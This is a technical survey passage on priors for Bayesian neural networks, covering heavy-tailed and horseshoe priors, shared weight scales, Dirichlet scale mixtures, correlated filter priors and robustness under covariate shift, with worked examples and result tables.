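Agapiou, Castillo and Egels (2026), in *Leveraging tails for adaptation*, studied priors between the Gaussian and the Cauchy. The density is proportional to $e^{-|w|^p/p}$, which is Gaussian at $p = 2$, Laplace at $p = 1$ and heavier-tailed below that. Suppose the true function is a sum of cosines with $\beta = 1$ and the prior is set for a smoother function, with $\beta = 2$. Their theorem gives an error proportional to $n^{-0.20}$ for Gaussian coefficients, $n^{-0.25}$ for Laplace ones and $n^{-0.29}$ at $p = 1/2$. The best possible rate, $n^{-0.33}$, requires $p$ to approach zero. A matching lower bound shows that no Laplace prior of this kind can reach it.

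They also tested ReLU networks with one hidden layer of about $\sqrt n$ units on data with one input variable. The table gives the error of the posterior mean, averaged over 100 datasets. The formula for the prior scale uses the true smoothness in the middle columns but not in the last two.

| Tail exponent $p$ | $n=400$, smoothness known | $n=4{,}000$, smoothness known | $n=400$, unknown | $n=4{,}000$, unknown |
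|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Gaussian) | 0.290 | 0.211 | 0.857 | 0.902 |
| 1 (Laplace) | 0.154 | 0.108 | 0.347 | 0.347 |
| 1/2 | 0.079 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| 1/4 | 0.066 | 0.041 | 0.068 | 0.050 |

Heavier-tailed priors did better in every column, and the choice of scale mattered much less with them. But these scales were deliberately small, following the theory, and a Gaussian prior cannot compensate for a scale that is too small. The comparison would have been fairer if the Gaussian's variance had been tuned on the data. The networks were also simpler than real ones. Each hidden unit switched on at a fixed point, so only the output weights and one bias were random and the model was linear in them.

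The heavier tails made sampling slower. Agapiou and colleagues sampled a Gaussian variable $\xi$ for each weight and transformed it into $|\xi|^{2/p-1}\xi$. At $p = 1/4$, $\xi = 2$ becomes 256, so small changes in $\xi$ can cause large changes in the function, and the sampler needed smaller steps and more iterations. Fortuin, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues had milder sampling problems with the Student-t. In their fully connected networks, $\hat R$ for the log prior was about 1.10 with the Student-t and 1.00 with the Gaussian.

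### Heavy tails as an initialiser

A heavy-tailed prior allows a few weights to be large, and the data determine which ones. Initialising from the same distribution makes a few randomly chosen weights large before training, so the network may start with its strongest connections attached to useless features.

Scaling is the most immediate problem, because He's rule depends on the variance, which is infinite for a Cauchy distribution. In a network with layers of 1,000 tanh units, dividing Cauchy weights by $\sqrt n$ instead of $n$ makes the sum entering each unit about 32 times too large, and nearly every unit saturates.

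Even with the right scaling, training varies greatly from one random seed to the next. In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient for a unit's incoming weights is proportional to its output weight, so the sum of the squared output weights governs how steep the loss is. For Gaussian weights scaled by $1/\sqrt n$, this sum is always close to 1 in a wide layer. For Cauchy weights scaled by $1/n$, its median is 1.4, but it is below 0.24 in a tenth of networks and above 40 in another tenth. A step size that works for the median network is therefore likely to make training diverge in the steepest tenth.

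Heavy-tailed distributions with finite variance avoid most of these problems. In a wide layer, initial weights drawn from a Laplace or Student-t distribution with He's variance behave almost like Gaussian weights, so they also have little advantage over them.

Some evidence favours heavy-tailed initialisation. *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) cites a 2022 study by Qu and colleagues of feed-forward networks with heavy-tailed weights. The 2022 study found that these networks have an extended critical region between order and chaos, whereas Gaussian networks have only a critical line, and that SGD trained most efficiently inside that region. A wider region would make the scale of the initialiser easier to choose. But the 2025 paper analyses the activity of random networks, so it does not test whether training improves.

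Work on choosing initialisers still focuses on variance. *Optimal Initialization Scale for Neural Networks with Locally Quadratic Loss Landscapes* (Horii and Has, 2025) derived the condition that the variance of Gaussian starting weights should equal the average squared weight late in training. Initialising this way beat He's rule for a simple fully connected network on MNIST, but He's rule was best for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Neither result is evidence about the shape of the distribution. For a Bayesian network with a heavy-tailed prior, it is safer to start the sampler from Gaussian weights with He's variances and put the heavy tails only in the log prior.

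## Letting groups of weights share a scale

Independent heavy-tailed weights become large one at a time. If a group of weights shares one random scale, the whole group tends to be large or small together. The construction is

$$w_k = r\,z_k,$$

where the $z_k$ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and the positive random number $r$ is the same for every weight in the group. Given $r$, the weights are independent Gaussians with variance $r^2$. If $r^2$ has an inverse-gamma distribution with shape and scale both equal to $\nu/2$, the group follows a multivariate Student-t distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom.

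### Uncorrelated but dependent

The covariance of two weights in the group is $E[r^2]\,E[z_1]\,E[z_2] = 0$, so a large positive weight does not make its neighbours more likely to be positive. (That requires non-zero covariances, a different kind of prior.) But the squares of the weights do vary together, with correlation

$$\frac{E[r^4] - E[r^2]^2}{3E[r^4] - E[r^2]^2}.$$

With six degrees of freedom, $E[r^2] = 1.5$ and $E[r^4] = 4.5$, so the correlation is 2.25/11.25 = 0.2. For any $\nu > 4$ it is $1/(\nu-1)$. Observing a weight of 4 in the group raises the expected variance of the others from 1.5 to 4.4, while observing a weight of 0 lowers it to 1.2.

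The main design decision is which weights share a scale. For a layer of 100 units with 100 weights each, where every scale has six degrees of freedom, the table shows how much the mean squared weight varies between draws from the prior, as a percentage of its average.

| Scales | Mean square of one unit's weights | Mean square of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|
| None (Gaussian) | 14% | 1.4% |
| One per weight | 22% | 2.2% |
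| One per unit | 102% | 10% |
| One per layer | 102% | 100% |

With one scale per weight, the weights are independent Student-t variables, and averaging over many of them fixes the size of each unit almost as tightly as a Gaussian prior does. One scale per unit lets some units be strong and others nearly off. One scale per layer keeps the units equally strong but lets the layer's overall size vary. Tran and colleagues used random variances shared across each layer.

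### One scale per input

Automatic relevance determination, which MacKay and Neal developed in the 1990s, gives the weights leaving each input a shared scale. If an input is irrelevant, fitting the scales to the data shrinks its scale towards zero, so the input has almost no effect on the network's output.

Suppose ten weights leave an input, and the data give an independent estimate of each with noise variance 1. If the weights share a prior variance $v$, each estimate has variance $v + 1$. The evidence is therefore highest when $v$ equals the mean squared estimate minus 1, or zero if that is negative. A mean square of 5 gives $v = 4$, and each weight's posterior mean is four fifths of its estimate. A mean square of 0.9 gives $v = 0$, which removes the input. Grouping makes this decision more reliable. For an irrelevant input, the mean square of ten estimates has mean 1 and standard deviation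 0.45, while the square of a single estimate has the same mean and standard deviation 1.41.

### The horseshoe

The horseshoe prior combines a global scale $\tau$, which pulls everything towards zero, with a local scale $r_j$ that lets group $j$ escape:

$$w_{jk} = \tau\, r_j\, z_{jk}, \qquad r_j \sim \text{half-Cauchy}(1), \qquad \tau \sim \text{half-Cauchy}(\tau_0).$$

A half-Cauchy variable is the absolute value of a Cauchy variable, so it is often small and occasionally enormous. The effect is easiest to see in linear regression with $n$ examples, noise standard deviation $s$, and standardised, uncorrelated inputs that each have their own local scale. The posterior mean of a weight is then $1-\kappa_j$ times its least-squares estimate, where

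$$\kappa_j = \frac{1}{1 + u^2 r_j^2}, \qquad u = \frac{\sqrt n\,\tau}{s}.$$

At $u = 1$, the density of $\kappa_j$ is U-shaped, which gives the prior its name. About a fifth of the weights keep more than 90% of their estimate, and another fifth lose more than 90%. At $u = 0.1$, 2% of the weights keep more than 90%, and 81% lose more than 90%. A Gaussian prior would shrink all the weights by the same factor.

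The average of $1 - \kappa_j$ is $u/(1+u)$, so among $p$ weights the expected number that escape shrinkage is about $pu/(1+u)$. Setting this equal to a guess $p_0$ and solving for $\tau$ gives Piironen and Vehtari's rule for the global scale,

$$\tau_0 = \frac{p_0}{p - p_0}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

If we expect four of ten inputs to be relevant and have 100 examples with noise of standard deviation 1, $\tau_0$ is 0.067. The number of relevant inputs is much easier to guess than a variance.

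The horseshoe prior barely regularises weights that escape shrinkage, which can make sampling unstable. The regularised horseshoe replaces the variance $\tau^2r_j^2$ with $c^2\tau^2r_j^2/(c^2 + \tau^2r_j^2)$, which cannot exceed $c^2$. With $c^2 = 4$, a variance of 100 becomes 3.85, while a variance of 0.01 hardly changes.

*Model Selection in Bayesian Neural Networks via Horseshoe Priors* (Ghosh, Yao and Doshi-Velez, 2019) gives each hidden unit one local scale for its incoming weights. When that scale is near zero, the unit's output barely depends on the input, so the data determine how many units the layer effectively has. *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning* (Louizos, Ullrich and Welling, 2017) uses shared scales to remove whole units and to store the remaining weights at lower numerical precision.

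Under a horseshoe, the posterior of an irrelevant weight still gives some probability to small non-zero values, so pruning requires a cutoff. Rosa, Arbel and Nguyen (2026), in *Empowering Bayes with sources of uncertainty*, propose an objective that makes the pruning decision clearer. It adds to the expected loss a penalty for moving each block of parameters away from its prior, with a separate multiplier on each penalty. If the multiplier on the local scales is near zero, inference nearly optimises them, while the other parameters keep their full uncertainty. The irrelevant weights then concentrate sharply near zero, which allows automatic pruning. The result is no longer the ordinary posterior, which requires every multiplier to be 1.

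### Dropout as a scale mixture

Dropout has the same effect as multiplying all of a unit's outgoing weights by one random number, either 0 or 1. If the weights are Gaussian, the result is a scale mixture with one scale per unit.

Dropout is an imperfect analogy for a prior on unit scales, because it redraws each unit's on/off multiplier for every batch and keeps the probabilities fixed. Under a prior of the same form, each unit would have one scale, and the data would change the probability that it is on. Variational dropout learns the noise level of each weight, and Molchanov and colleagues found in 2017 that it gave extremely sparse networks with almost no loss of accuracy. But Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani showed in 2018 that its implied prior has an infinite integral, which makes the posterior pathological.

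### Making the weights compete

With one horseshoe scale per unit, a unit that escapes shrinkage leaves all of its incoming weights free, including those from irrelevant inputs. Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026), in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, instead give each unit a variance budget and divide it among the incoming weights:

$$w_{jk} = \tau\, r_j \sqrt{\xi_{jk}}\; z_{jk}, \qquad (\xi_{j1},\dots,\xi_{jp}) \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha,\dots,\alpha).$$

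The shares $\xi_{jk}$ are positive and add up to 1, so one weight can receive more variance only if others receive less. A larger constant $\alpha$ tends to make the shares more equal. With $p$ inputs, the sum of the squared shares averages $(\alpha+1)/(p\alpha+1)$, and the reciprocal of this average is roughly the number of inputs that share the variance. For ten inputs, that number is 1.8 at $\alpha = 0.1$ (the value in the published code), 5.5 at $\alpha = 1$ and 9.2 at $\alpha = 10$.

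The variances of two weights that compete for a shared budget can still be positively correlated, because a large budget raises both. Arnstad and colleagues show that the correlation is negative if the variance of $r_j^2$ divided by its squared mean is below $1/(p\alpha)$, and positive if it is above. For the inverse-gamma scale with six degrees of freedom, this ratio is 1, so the correlation is zero with ten inputs and $\alpha = 0.1$. With 20 inputs and the same $\alpha$, it is positive.

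They tested the prior on networks with one hidden layer of 16 tanh units, applying it only to the first layer. They sampled with a self-tuning form of HMC, using four chains of 1,000 samples each. The first task was an artificial regression problem with ten inputs, five of which affect the target. The noise has standard deviation 1, so no method can have an expected error below 1. Each entry in the table is a root-mean-square test error averaged over five datasets.

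| Prior on first-layer weights | 100 examples | 200 examples | 500 examples | 100 examples, correlated inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.60 | 1.44 | 1.15 | 2.55 |
| Regularised horseshoe | 2.08 | 1.26 | 1.11 | 1.58 |
| Dirichlet, half-Cauchy budget | 2.36 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.85 |
| Dirichlet, half-Student-t budget ($\nu=3$) | 1.89 | 1.25 | 1.11 | 1.52 |

The network has 193 parameters, so the prior matters most with 100 examples, and most of the differences between priors disappear by 500. The Gaussian's variance was not tuned to the data, which may partly explain why it performed worse.

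The competition itself does not seem to improve predictions. Arnstad and colleagues replaced the Dirichlet shares with independent ones that had the same individual distributions. With 100 examples and a half-Cauchy budget, the error was 1.91, compared with 2.36 for the Dirichlet. With a half-Student-t budget it was 1.90, about the same as for the Dirichlet. The independent shares left far more parameters effectively in use, so the reason to prefer the Dirichlet is sparsity.

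Pruning gave clearer results. Arnstad and colleagues used data on 4,177 abalone shells to predict age from eight strongly correlated measurements. With the full training set, all the priors had test errors between 1.95 and 1.99. They then deleted the smallest weights from each posterior sample. The error of the Dirichlet prior with the half-Cauchy budget stayed nearly constant until about 90% of the weights were gone, and the error of the half-Student-t version stayed nearly constant until about 80%. The Gaussian and the regularised horseshoe began to get worse when 40–50% of the weights were gone.

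In a third experiment, on 569 breast tumours, networks with each of the three shrinkage priors classified 110 of the 114 test cases correctly, and the network with the Gaussian prior classified 107 correctly. Arnstad and colleagues then changed the inputs slightly in the direction that most increased the loss. The predicted class was fully stable in 76% of cases under the half-Student-t prior, compared with 58% under both the Gaussian and the regularised horseshoe. These results are only suggestive, because the experiment used few test cases and a single small architecture.

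### One random scale in a very wide network

If only the last layer has a random scale $r$, then in the wide limit the outputs given $r$ follow a Gaussian process with kernel $r^2K$, where $K$ is the usual kernel. Averaging over an inverse-gamma $r^2$ gives a Student-t process, whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Student-t.

The data can update $r^2$, but they can't change the shape of the kernel. With $n$ noise-free targets $y$, the expected value of $r^2$ becomes

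$$\frac{\nu + y^\top K^{-1}y}{\nu + n - 2}.$$

Suppose $\nu = 6$ and the 100 targets are twice as large as the kernel implies, so that $y^\top K^{-1}y = 400$. The predictive variance is then 3.9 times that of the Gaussian process with kernel $K$, while the predictive mean is the same. A random output scale therefore corrects the width of the error bars, but the network still learns no features. *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (Apollonio, Franzina and Torrisi, 2025) cites a proof that the posterior of a wide network converges to a Student-t process when the last layer's variance and the noise variance both have an inverse-gamma prior.

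### One scale per unit in a very wide network

Lee, Ayed and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Weights*, studied networks in which all the outgoing weights of a hidden unit share a random variance. (This is Hoil Lee, not the Lee of the deep kernel recursion.) They assume that the sum of these variances over a layer settles to some finite random or constant value as the layer widens. Then the sum always has two parts. One is a constant $a$, spread so thinly over the layer that no single unit matters. The other is a collection of individual variances $v_1, v_2, \dots$ that do not shrink to zero however wide the layer becomes. For one hidden layer with Gaussian weights of variance 1 after the scales, the limiting kernel is

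$$K(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + a\,E[h(x)h(x')] + \sum_i v_i\,h_i(x)\,h_i(x').$$

The Lévy measure determines the $v_i$ by assigning to each range of variances the expected number of surviving units in that range. If this measure is zero everywhere, the sum disappears and the limit is an ordinary Gaussian process. Otherwise the kernel is random, because it depends on which features $h_i$ the surviving units happen to compute, and the limit is a mixture of Gaussian processes. The table gives examples for ReLU layers of $H$ units.

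| Variance of a unit's outgoing weights | Units that keep their influence | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| $2/H$ for every unit | none | Gaussian process |
| Inverse-gamma with mean $2/H$ | none | the same Gaussian process |
| 1 with probability $2/H$, otherwise 0 | a random number, 2 on average | mixture |
| Beta distribution with mean about $2/H$ | infinitely many, falling off exponentially | mixture |
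| Squared half-Cauchy, scaled by $1/H^2$ | infinitely many, falling off as a power law | mixture, with Cauchy outputs |

The inverse-gamma row shows how such a prior can fail to preserve features. If each variance is $1/H$ times a random number whose distribution has a finite mean and does not depend on $H$, the randomness averages out as the layer widens, by the law of large numbers. Features survive only if the mean is infinite, as with the horseshoe, or if the distribution becomes more extreme with width.

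When a hidden unit's outgoing weights share a scale, a unit that strongly affects one output strongly affects all of them, unlike with independent Cauchy weights. Lee and colleagues found that in networks with 2,000 hidden units, the correlation between the squares of two outputs was 0.002 for the Gaussian prior, 0.005 for the inverse-gamma and 0.30 for the beta.

They also proved that if $a = 0$ and one keeps any fixed fraction of the units, choosing those with the largest variances, the error from deleting the rest tends to zero as the layers widen. To test this, they used SG-MCMC to sample from the posterior of networks with three hidden layers of 2,000 units. The table gives accuracy on MNIST after pruning.

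| Units removed | Gaussian | Horseshoe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| 80% | 13.1% | 97.9% |
| 95% | 9.7% | 97.6% |
| 98% | 9.5% | 88.0% |

The posterior experiment exaggerates the horseshoe's advantage in pruning because its Gaussian baseline was weak. With ordinary training and a penalty derived from the prior, the Gaussian network reached 97.4%, and still reached 95.6% after 80% of its units were removed. The horseshoe does have an advantage when more units are removed. At 95% removed, the Gaussian network fell to 23.9%, while the horseshoe stayed at 97.9%.

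### What the data can change in the limit

Apollonio and colleagues proved that, for regression with Gaussian noise, the posterior of these wide networks is also a mixture of Gaussians. For each kernel, the prediction is ordinary Gaussian process regression. Kernels that explain the targets better get more weight in the posterior, which is how a network with surviving units learns features even at infinite width.

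For example, suppose two kernels are equally probable under the prior. Both give the output variance 1 at two training inputs, but the first gives a correlation of 0.9 between them and the second gives 0. If both targets are 1 and the noise variance is 0.5, the posterior odds are 1.6 to 1 in favour of the first kernel. If the network has ten outputs, all with these targets, the odds are about 113 to 1, because every output uses the same kernel. If the kernel were fixed, the extra outputs would not change the predictions for the first.

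The proof requires the kernel matrix on the training inputs to be invertible. This can fail when only a few units survive. Without biases, two surviving units give a matrix of rank at most 2, however many training examples there are. When the training inputs are linearly independent, the matrix is invertible if every layer has either a positive $a$ or infinitely many surviving units.

### Why inference is hard

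A small scale $r$ forces all the weights in its group to be small, so the joint distribution of scale and weights is shaped like a funnel, wide where $r$ is large and narrowing to a neck where $r$ is close to zero. HMC uses one step size everywhere, but for a Gaussian with standard deviation $r$, steps larger than $2r$ are unstable. A step of 0.5 therefore works at $r = 1$ but is 25 times the limit at $r = 0.01$. The sampler then either diverges or avoids the neck, where units are switched off.

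Under a half-Cauchy prior on $r$, MAP estimation has a worse problem, because the most probable point has every group at zero whatever the data are. For ten weights at zero, the density given $r$ is proportional to $r^{-10}$, so reducing $r$ from 1 to 0.01 multiplies it by $10^{20}$, and the prior does not offset this growth.

Mean-field variational inference fails in a different way, even with no data, because it treats the scale and the weights as independent. Suppose 100 weights share a variance $r^2$ that is inverse-gamma with six degrees of freedom, mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1.5. The best mean-field fit to this prior gives $r^2$ a mean of 1.02 and a standard deviation of 0.14, and gives each weight a variance of 1. The fit greatly understates the uncertainty about the scale and removes the dependence between the weights.

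The non-centred form addresses all of these problems by treating $r$ and $z_k$ as the unknowns and computing $w_k = r z_k$. Under the prior, $r$ and $z_k$ are independent, so there is no funnel and a factorised approximation can be exact. But informative data make $r$ and $z_k$ strongly dependent in the posterior. If the data fix a weight at 2, then $r = 1$ with $z = 2$ fits as well as $r = 2$ with $z = 1$, and the posterior follows a thin curved ridge. The centred form is better for groups whose weights are closely determined by the data.

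Arnstad and colleagues used the non-centred form and still had trouble sampling. With 100 examples, the ratio of divergent steps to samples was 0.59 for the Dirichlet prior with the half-Cauchy budget, compared with 0.004 for the Gaussian and 0.007 for the regularised horseshoe. The chains agreed well on the network's outputs, and smaller steps improved the diagnostics without changing the predictions much. The uncertainty estimates for individual weights are less trustworthy.

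Updating a Student-t approximation directly takes less computation. Amirkhanian and Huber (2025), in *From Overfitting to Reliability*, start from an inverse-gamma or inverse-Wishart prior on the variances and process one example at a time with closed-form formulas. They set the covariances between weights to zero, so the approximation has only about two parameters per weight. But each example adds one degree of freedom, so after 1,000 examples the distribution is practically Gaussian and the squares of two weights in a group correlate at about 0.001. The shared scale can therefore help only early in training.

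### When a shared scale is worth the trouble

The case for group scales is strongest when the dataset is small and has many inputs, most of them probably irrelevant. One scale per input or a regularised horseshoe can then express the belief that most inputs are irrelevant, which a Gaussian prior cannot, and the network is small enough for HMC. With several thousand examples, as in the abalone data, the gain in accuracy is usually too small to justify the harder sampling.

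Pruning is a separate reason to let groups of weights share a scale, and it applies to large datasets too. One scale per unit is the natural choice for pruning because deleting a whole unit saves computation on ordinary hardware, whereas deleting scattered weights often does not. The Dirichlet version is worth trying for finding which inputs each unit uses.

If only the size of the outputs is uncertain, one random scale on the last layer is enough, and it adds a single unknown to the model. For any grouping, mean-field inference in the centred form is a poor way to fit the model because it discards the dependence that the shared scale is meant to create.

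## Choosing correlations between weights

Weights that share a random scale depend on one another, but their covariance is still zero. A prior with positive covariances between neighbouring weights can make them likely to have the same sign. This suits image filters, where adjacent weights multiply adjacent pixels, and it can make predictions degrade less when test inputs differ from the training inputs.

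### Writing and sampling a correlated prior

A zero-mean Gaussian prior with covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has

$$-\log p(w) = \tfrac12\, w^\top\Sigma^{-1}w + \tfrac12\log\det\Sigma + \text{constant}.$$

If $\Sigma = LL^\top$ is a Cholesky decomposition and $z$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussians, then $w = Lz$ is a sample from the zero-mean Gaussian prior with covariance $\Sigma$. For two weights with variance 1 and correlation 0.8, the rows of $L$ are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), so $z = (1, -0.5)$ gives $w = (1, 0.5)$. The quadratic term $\frac{1}{2} w^\top \Sigma^{-1} w$ in the negative log prior is 0.56 for the weights (1, 1) and 5 for (1, −1), whereas under an independent prior with the same variances it is 1 for both. In MAP training, this term replaces weight decay.

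A layer of 100 units with 100 inputs has 10,000 weights, and their full covariance matrix has about 50 million distinct entries. The matrix normal distribution needs far fewer. It draws a matrix $G$ of independent standard Gaussians and sets

$$W = A\,G\,B^\top, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(W_{ij}, W_{kl}) = U_{ik}V_{jl}, \qquad U = AA^\top,\; V = BB^\top.$$

$U$ is the row covariance and $V$ the column covariance, and in this example they have 10,100 distinct entries between them. For a matrix with $m$ rows and $p$ columns,

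$$-\log p(W) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\big(V^{-1}W^\top U^{-1}W\big) + \tfrac p2\log\det U + \tfrac m2\log\det V + \text{constant}.$$

Doubling $U$ and halving $V$ leaves the prior unchanged, so it is best to give one of them a unit diagonal. Using fewer parameters also restricts the correlations. If two rows have correlation 0.5 and two columns have correlation 0.4, then two weights from those rows and columns that differ in both row and column must have correlation 0.2.

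If each row holds one unit's incoming weights, then $Wx = AG(B^\top x)$. A column covariance therefore has the same effect as multiplying the layer's inputs by $B^\top$ and using independent weights. In the first layer, this preprocesses the data and changes the inner product $x\cdot x'$ in the wide-limit kernel to $x^\top Vx'$.

As in the non-centred form, treating $G$ as the unknown lets mean-field variational inference keep these correlations, because independent factors over $G$ still give correlated entries in $W$. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) instead gets correlated posteriors by writing $W$ as a product of two thin matrices with independent entries. At rank 15, a 100×100 layer then needs 3,000 entries instead of 10,000. Two weights in the same row have non-zero covariance only if the matching entries of the second matrix have non-zero means, so weights can be correlated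 in the posterior but are uncorrelated under a zero-mean prior.

### A spatial prior for image filters

A convolutional layer has one filter for each pair of input and output channels. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* tested a prior in which the covariance between two weights of a filter is $\sigma^2 e^{-d/\lambda}$, where $d$ is the distance between their positions and $\lambda = 1$. Different filters stay independent. In a 3×3 filter the correlations are:

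| Positions of the two weights | Distance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 1 | 0.37 |
| Diagonal neighbours | 1.41 | 0.24 |
| Two apart in a row or column | 2 | 0.14 |
| Two apart one way, one apart the other | 2.24 | 0.11 |
| Opposite corners | 2.83 | 0.06 |

Sampling a layer requires only one Cholesky factor of a 9×9 matrix, multiplied by a 9-row matrix of Gaussian samples with one column per filter. The distribution over each filter is not quite matrix normal, because multiplying a row correlation of 0.37 by a column correlation of 0.37 would give diagonal neighbours a correlation of 0.14 instead of 0.24.

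The prior favours smooth filters. On a patch where every pixel is 1, the filter's output has variance $25.3\sigma^2$, the sum of all 81 covariances. On a checkerboard of 1 and −1, the variance is $4.2\sigma^2$. Independent weights would give $9\sigma^2$ on both patches.

The correlations also increase the scale of the signal. The derivation of He's rule drops the cross terms between weights, but under this prior those terms are positive, and because ReLU outputs are never negative, they don't cancel. On flat patches, each layer makes the variance 2.8 times too large, so ten layers make it about 30,000 times too large. Anyone who uses this prior should reduce $\sigma^2$ until a prior predictive check gives sensible outputs.

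*Correlated Initialization for Correlated Data* (2020) argues for correlated starting weights by comparing how the signal's size changes across layers. It uses one-dimensional filters on a constant input, with weights uniform between $-u$ and $u$. For filters of width 3, each layer multiplies the average absolute output by $1.5u$ if the three weights are identical and by $0.81u$ if they are independent. After ten layers, the signal is about 460 times larger with identical weights. But giving independent weights a larger variance would also prevent the signal from vanishing, so the calculation supports adjusting the scale of the weights more than correlating them.

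### Correlations in trained filters

The exponential covariance imitates the correlations that *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* measured in trained networks. In a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, nearby weights within a filter were strongly correlated. Distant weights were negatively correlated in the first layer and roughly uncorrelated in the second. In a 20-layer residual network trained ten times on CIFAR-10, every layer had clear spatial correlations, which were stronger in later layers. The exponential covariance is always positive, so it cannot represent the negative correlations, and a single $\lambda$ shared across layers cannot capture the trend with depth.

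In the same SG-MCMC set-up that the team used for heavy-tailed priors, the correlated prior generally outperformed the isotropic Gaussian on image data. The gain was small for convolutional networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST and for residual networks on CIFAR-10 near $T = 1$. It was much larger for residual networks at lower temperatures, where the correlated prior also improved calibration and the detection of unfamiliar images. The priors ranked in the same order when the variance was four times larger or smaller, so the gain is probably not just an effect of scale. Chains for convolutional networks also mixed best under the correlated prior.

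The better prior made the cold posterior effect in residual networks stronger because its gain was largest at low temperatures. The team suggests that very cold networks tend to overfit CIFAR-10 and that the correlated prior reduces this overfitting. If a poor prior were the main cause of the effect, a better one should have weakened it. Removing random crops and flips almost eliminated the effect, which suggests that the cause is how the likelihood counts altered copies of an image, though an untested prior might still remove the effect.

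### Weight sharing in the wide limit

A locally connected network has the same connections as a convolutional network but uses a separate filter at each position instead of sharing weights. Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2018) proved in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* that the two have the same Gaussian process limit if the weights are independent and there is no pooling (averaging over positions). Bayesian inference with a very wide network therefore loses the main advantage of convolution. In their CIFAR-10 experiments with eight-layer networks, weight sharing clearly helped finite networks trained by SGD but made no difference to the corresponding Gaussian processes.

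Consider one convolutional layer followed by an output layer. Let $h_p(x)$ be a channel's value at position $p$, and let the output weights at positions $p$ and $p'$ have covariance $\Sigma_{pp'}$, divided by the number of channels. The wide-limit kernel is

$$K(x,x') = \sum_{p,p'}\Sigma_{pp'}\,E\big[h_p(x)\,h_{p'}(x')\big].$$

Weight sharing affects only the terms with $p \ne p'$, because those terms involve the same filter applied at two positions. Independent output weights make all these terms zero.

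Suppose a network takes two-pixel images and has no activation function, a filter that is a single weight of variance 1, and output weights of variance 1. The image (1, 0) and its shifted copy (0, 1) each have kernel value 1 with themselves and $\Sigma_{12}$ with each other, where $\Sigma_{12}$ is the covariance between the two output weights. If the network learns, without noise, that the output for the first image is 1, it predicts $\Sigma_{12}$ for the shifted copy. This prediction is 0 with independent output weights, 0.37 with the exponential covariance at distance 1, and 1 with perfectly correlated weights, which are equivalent to average pooling.

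*Correlated Weights in Infinite Limits of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Garriga-Alonso and van der Wilk, 2021) developed this remedy for networks of any depth. Its covariance $e^{-d/l}$ gives independent weights as $l$ goes to zero and average pooling as $l$ goes to infinity. On subsets of CIFAR-10, an intermediate $l$ in the last layer modestly outperformed average pooling. In earlier layers, correlated weights could replace pooling without hurting performance. A continuous parameter is easier to tune than a yes-or-no choice of architecture because gradients can adjust it.

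The kernel is slow to compute, however. For a pair of 32×32 images, it requires 1,024 covariances with independent weights and a single output position, but about a million with correlated weights. Garriga-Alonso and van der Wilk's results take about 10 days to reproduce on one graphics processor. A finite Bayesian network avoids this extra computation because it only needs the Cholesky factor of each small filter covariance.

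### Weights that the training data never test

Correlated priors can also help under covariate shift, when the test inputs come from a different distribution from the training inputs. The HMC networks that beat ensembles on clean CIFAR-10 images did worse on corrupted ones. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced this to weights that the training data leave undetermined.

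Some pixels near the edges of MNIST images are black, with value zero, in every training image, so the first-layer weights on them never affect the likelihood. If such a weight is independent of the other weights under the prior, its posterior equals its prior. If the prior variance is 1 and a noisy test image has the value 0.5 at that pixel, each hidden unit's weight on the pixel adds variance $0.5^2 = 0.25$ to the unit's sum, and 100 such pixels add 25.

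Averaging over the posterior doesn't cancel this noise in a nonlinear network. A ReLU unit whose input sum is −1 on the clean image outputs zero, but if the extra pixels add Gaussian noise of variance 25 to that sum, its average output becomes 1.5. In Bayesian linear regression, the noise increases the uncertainty but leaves the average prediction unchanged. The extra pixels don't affect a MAP network, because weight decay drives their weights to zero.

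The same thing happens whenever the training inputs have a fixed linear relationship. If two inputs are always equal in training, the data determine only the sum of their weights, and the difference between the weights keeps its prior distribution. In a convolutional network, only relationships within filter-sized patches matter. This explains why shifting the images does little harm, while adding random noise does a great deal of harm because it breaks every such relationship.

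The table gives accuracy on MNIST for networks with two hidden layers of 256 units.

| Method | Clean images | Gaussian noise | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 98.5% | 70.6% | 50.6% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 97.9% | 62.5% | 68.9% |
| HMC, Gaussian prior | 98.2% | 43.2% | 22.3% |

The most accurate inference method was the least robust to noise and changes in brightness. Mean-field inference is less affected because it cannot represent a posterior that is wide in one combination of weights and narrow in another. Laplace, Student-t and other heavy-tailed priors didn't solve the problem.

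Izmailov and colleagues found the same pattern with very small training sets, which leave many input directions unexplored. With 50 training images, HMC reached 53.4% accuracy and MAP 66.4%. With 1,000 images, their accuracies were nearly equal, at 90.3% and 90.2%.

### Matching the prior to the inputs

The proposed repair is to give first-layer weights little prior variance in directions where the inputs barely vary. After centring the inputs, compute their covariance matrix $\Sigma_x$ and use the prior

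$$w \sim \mathcal N(0,\; \alpha\Sigma_x + \epsilon I)$$

for each unit's incoming weights, with a small $\epsilon$ that keeps the matrix invertible. This is a matrix normal prior with independent rows, and it uses the training inputs but not the labels. For a convolutional layer, $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of the image patches. A weight on an always-black pixel now has variance $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the 100 pixels in the example add variance 0.0025 instead of 25.

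On MNIST images with Gaussian noise, the prior raised the accuracy of a small convolutional network from 32.7% to 58.3%. On impulse noise, which replaces random pixels with extreme values, accuracy rose from 90.7% to 96.5%. On CIFAR-10, networks with this prior were competitive with ensembles across many kinds of corruption, but they did worse than a single MAP network when the contrast changed.

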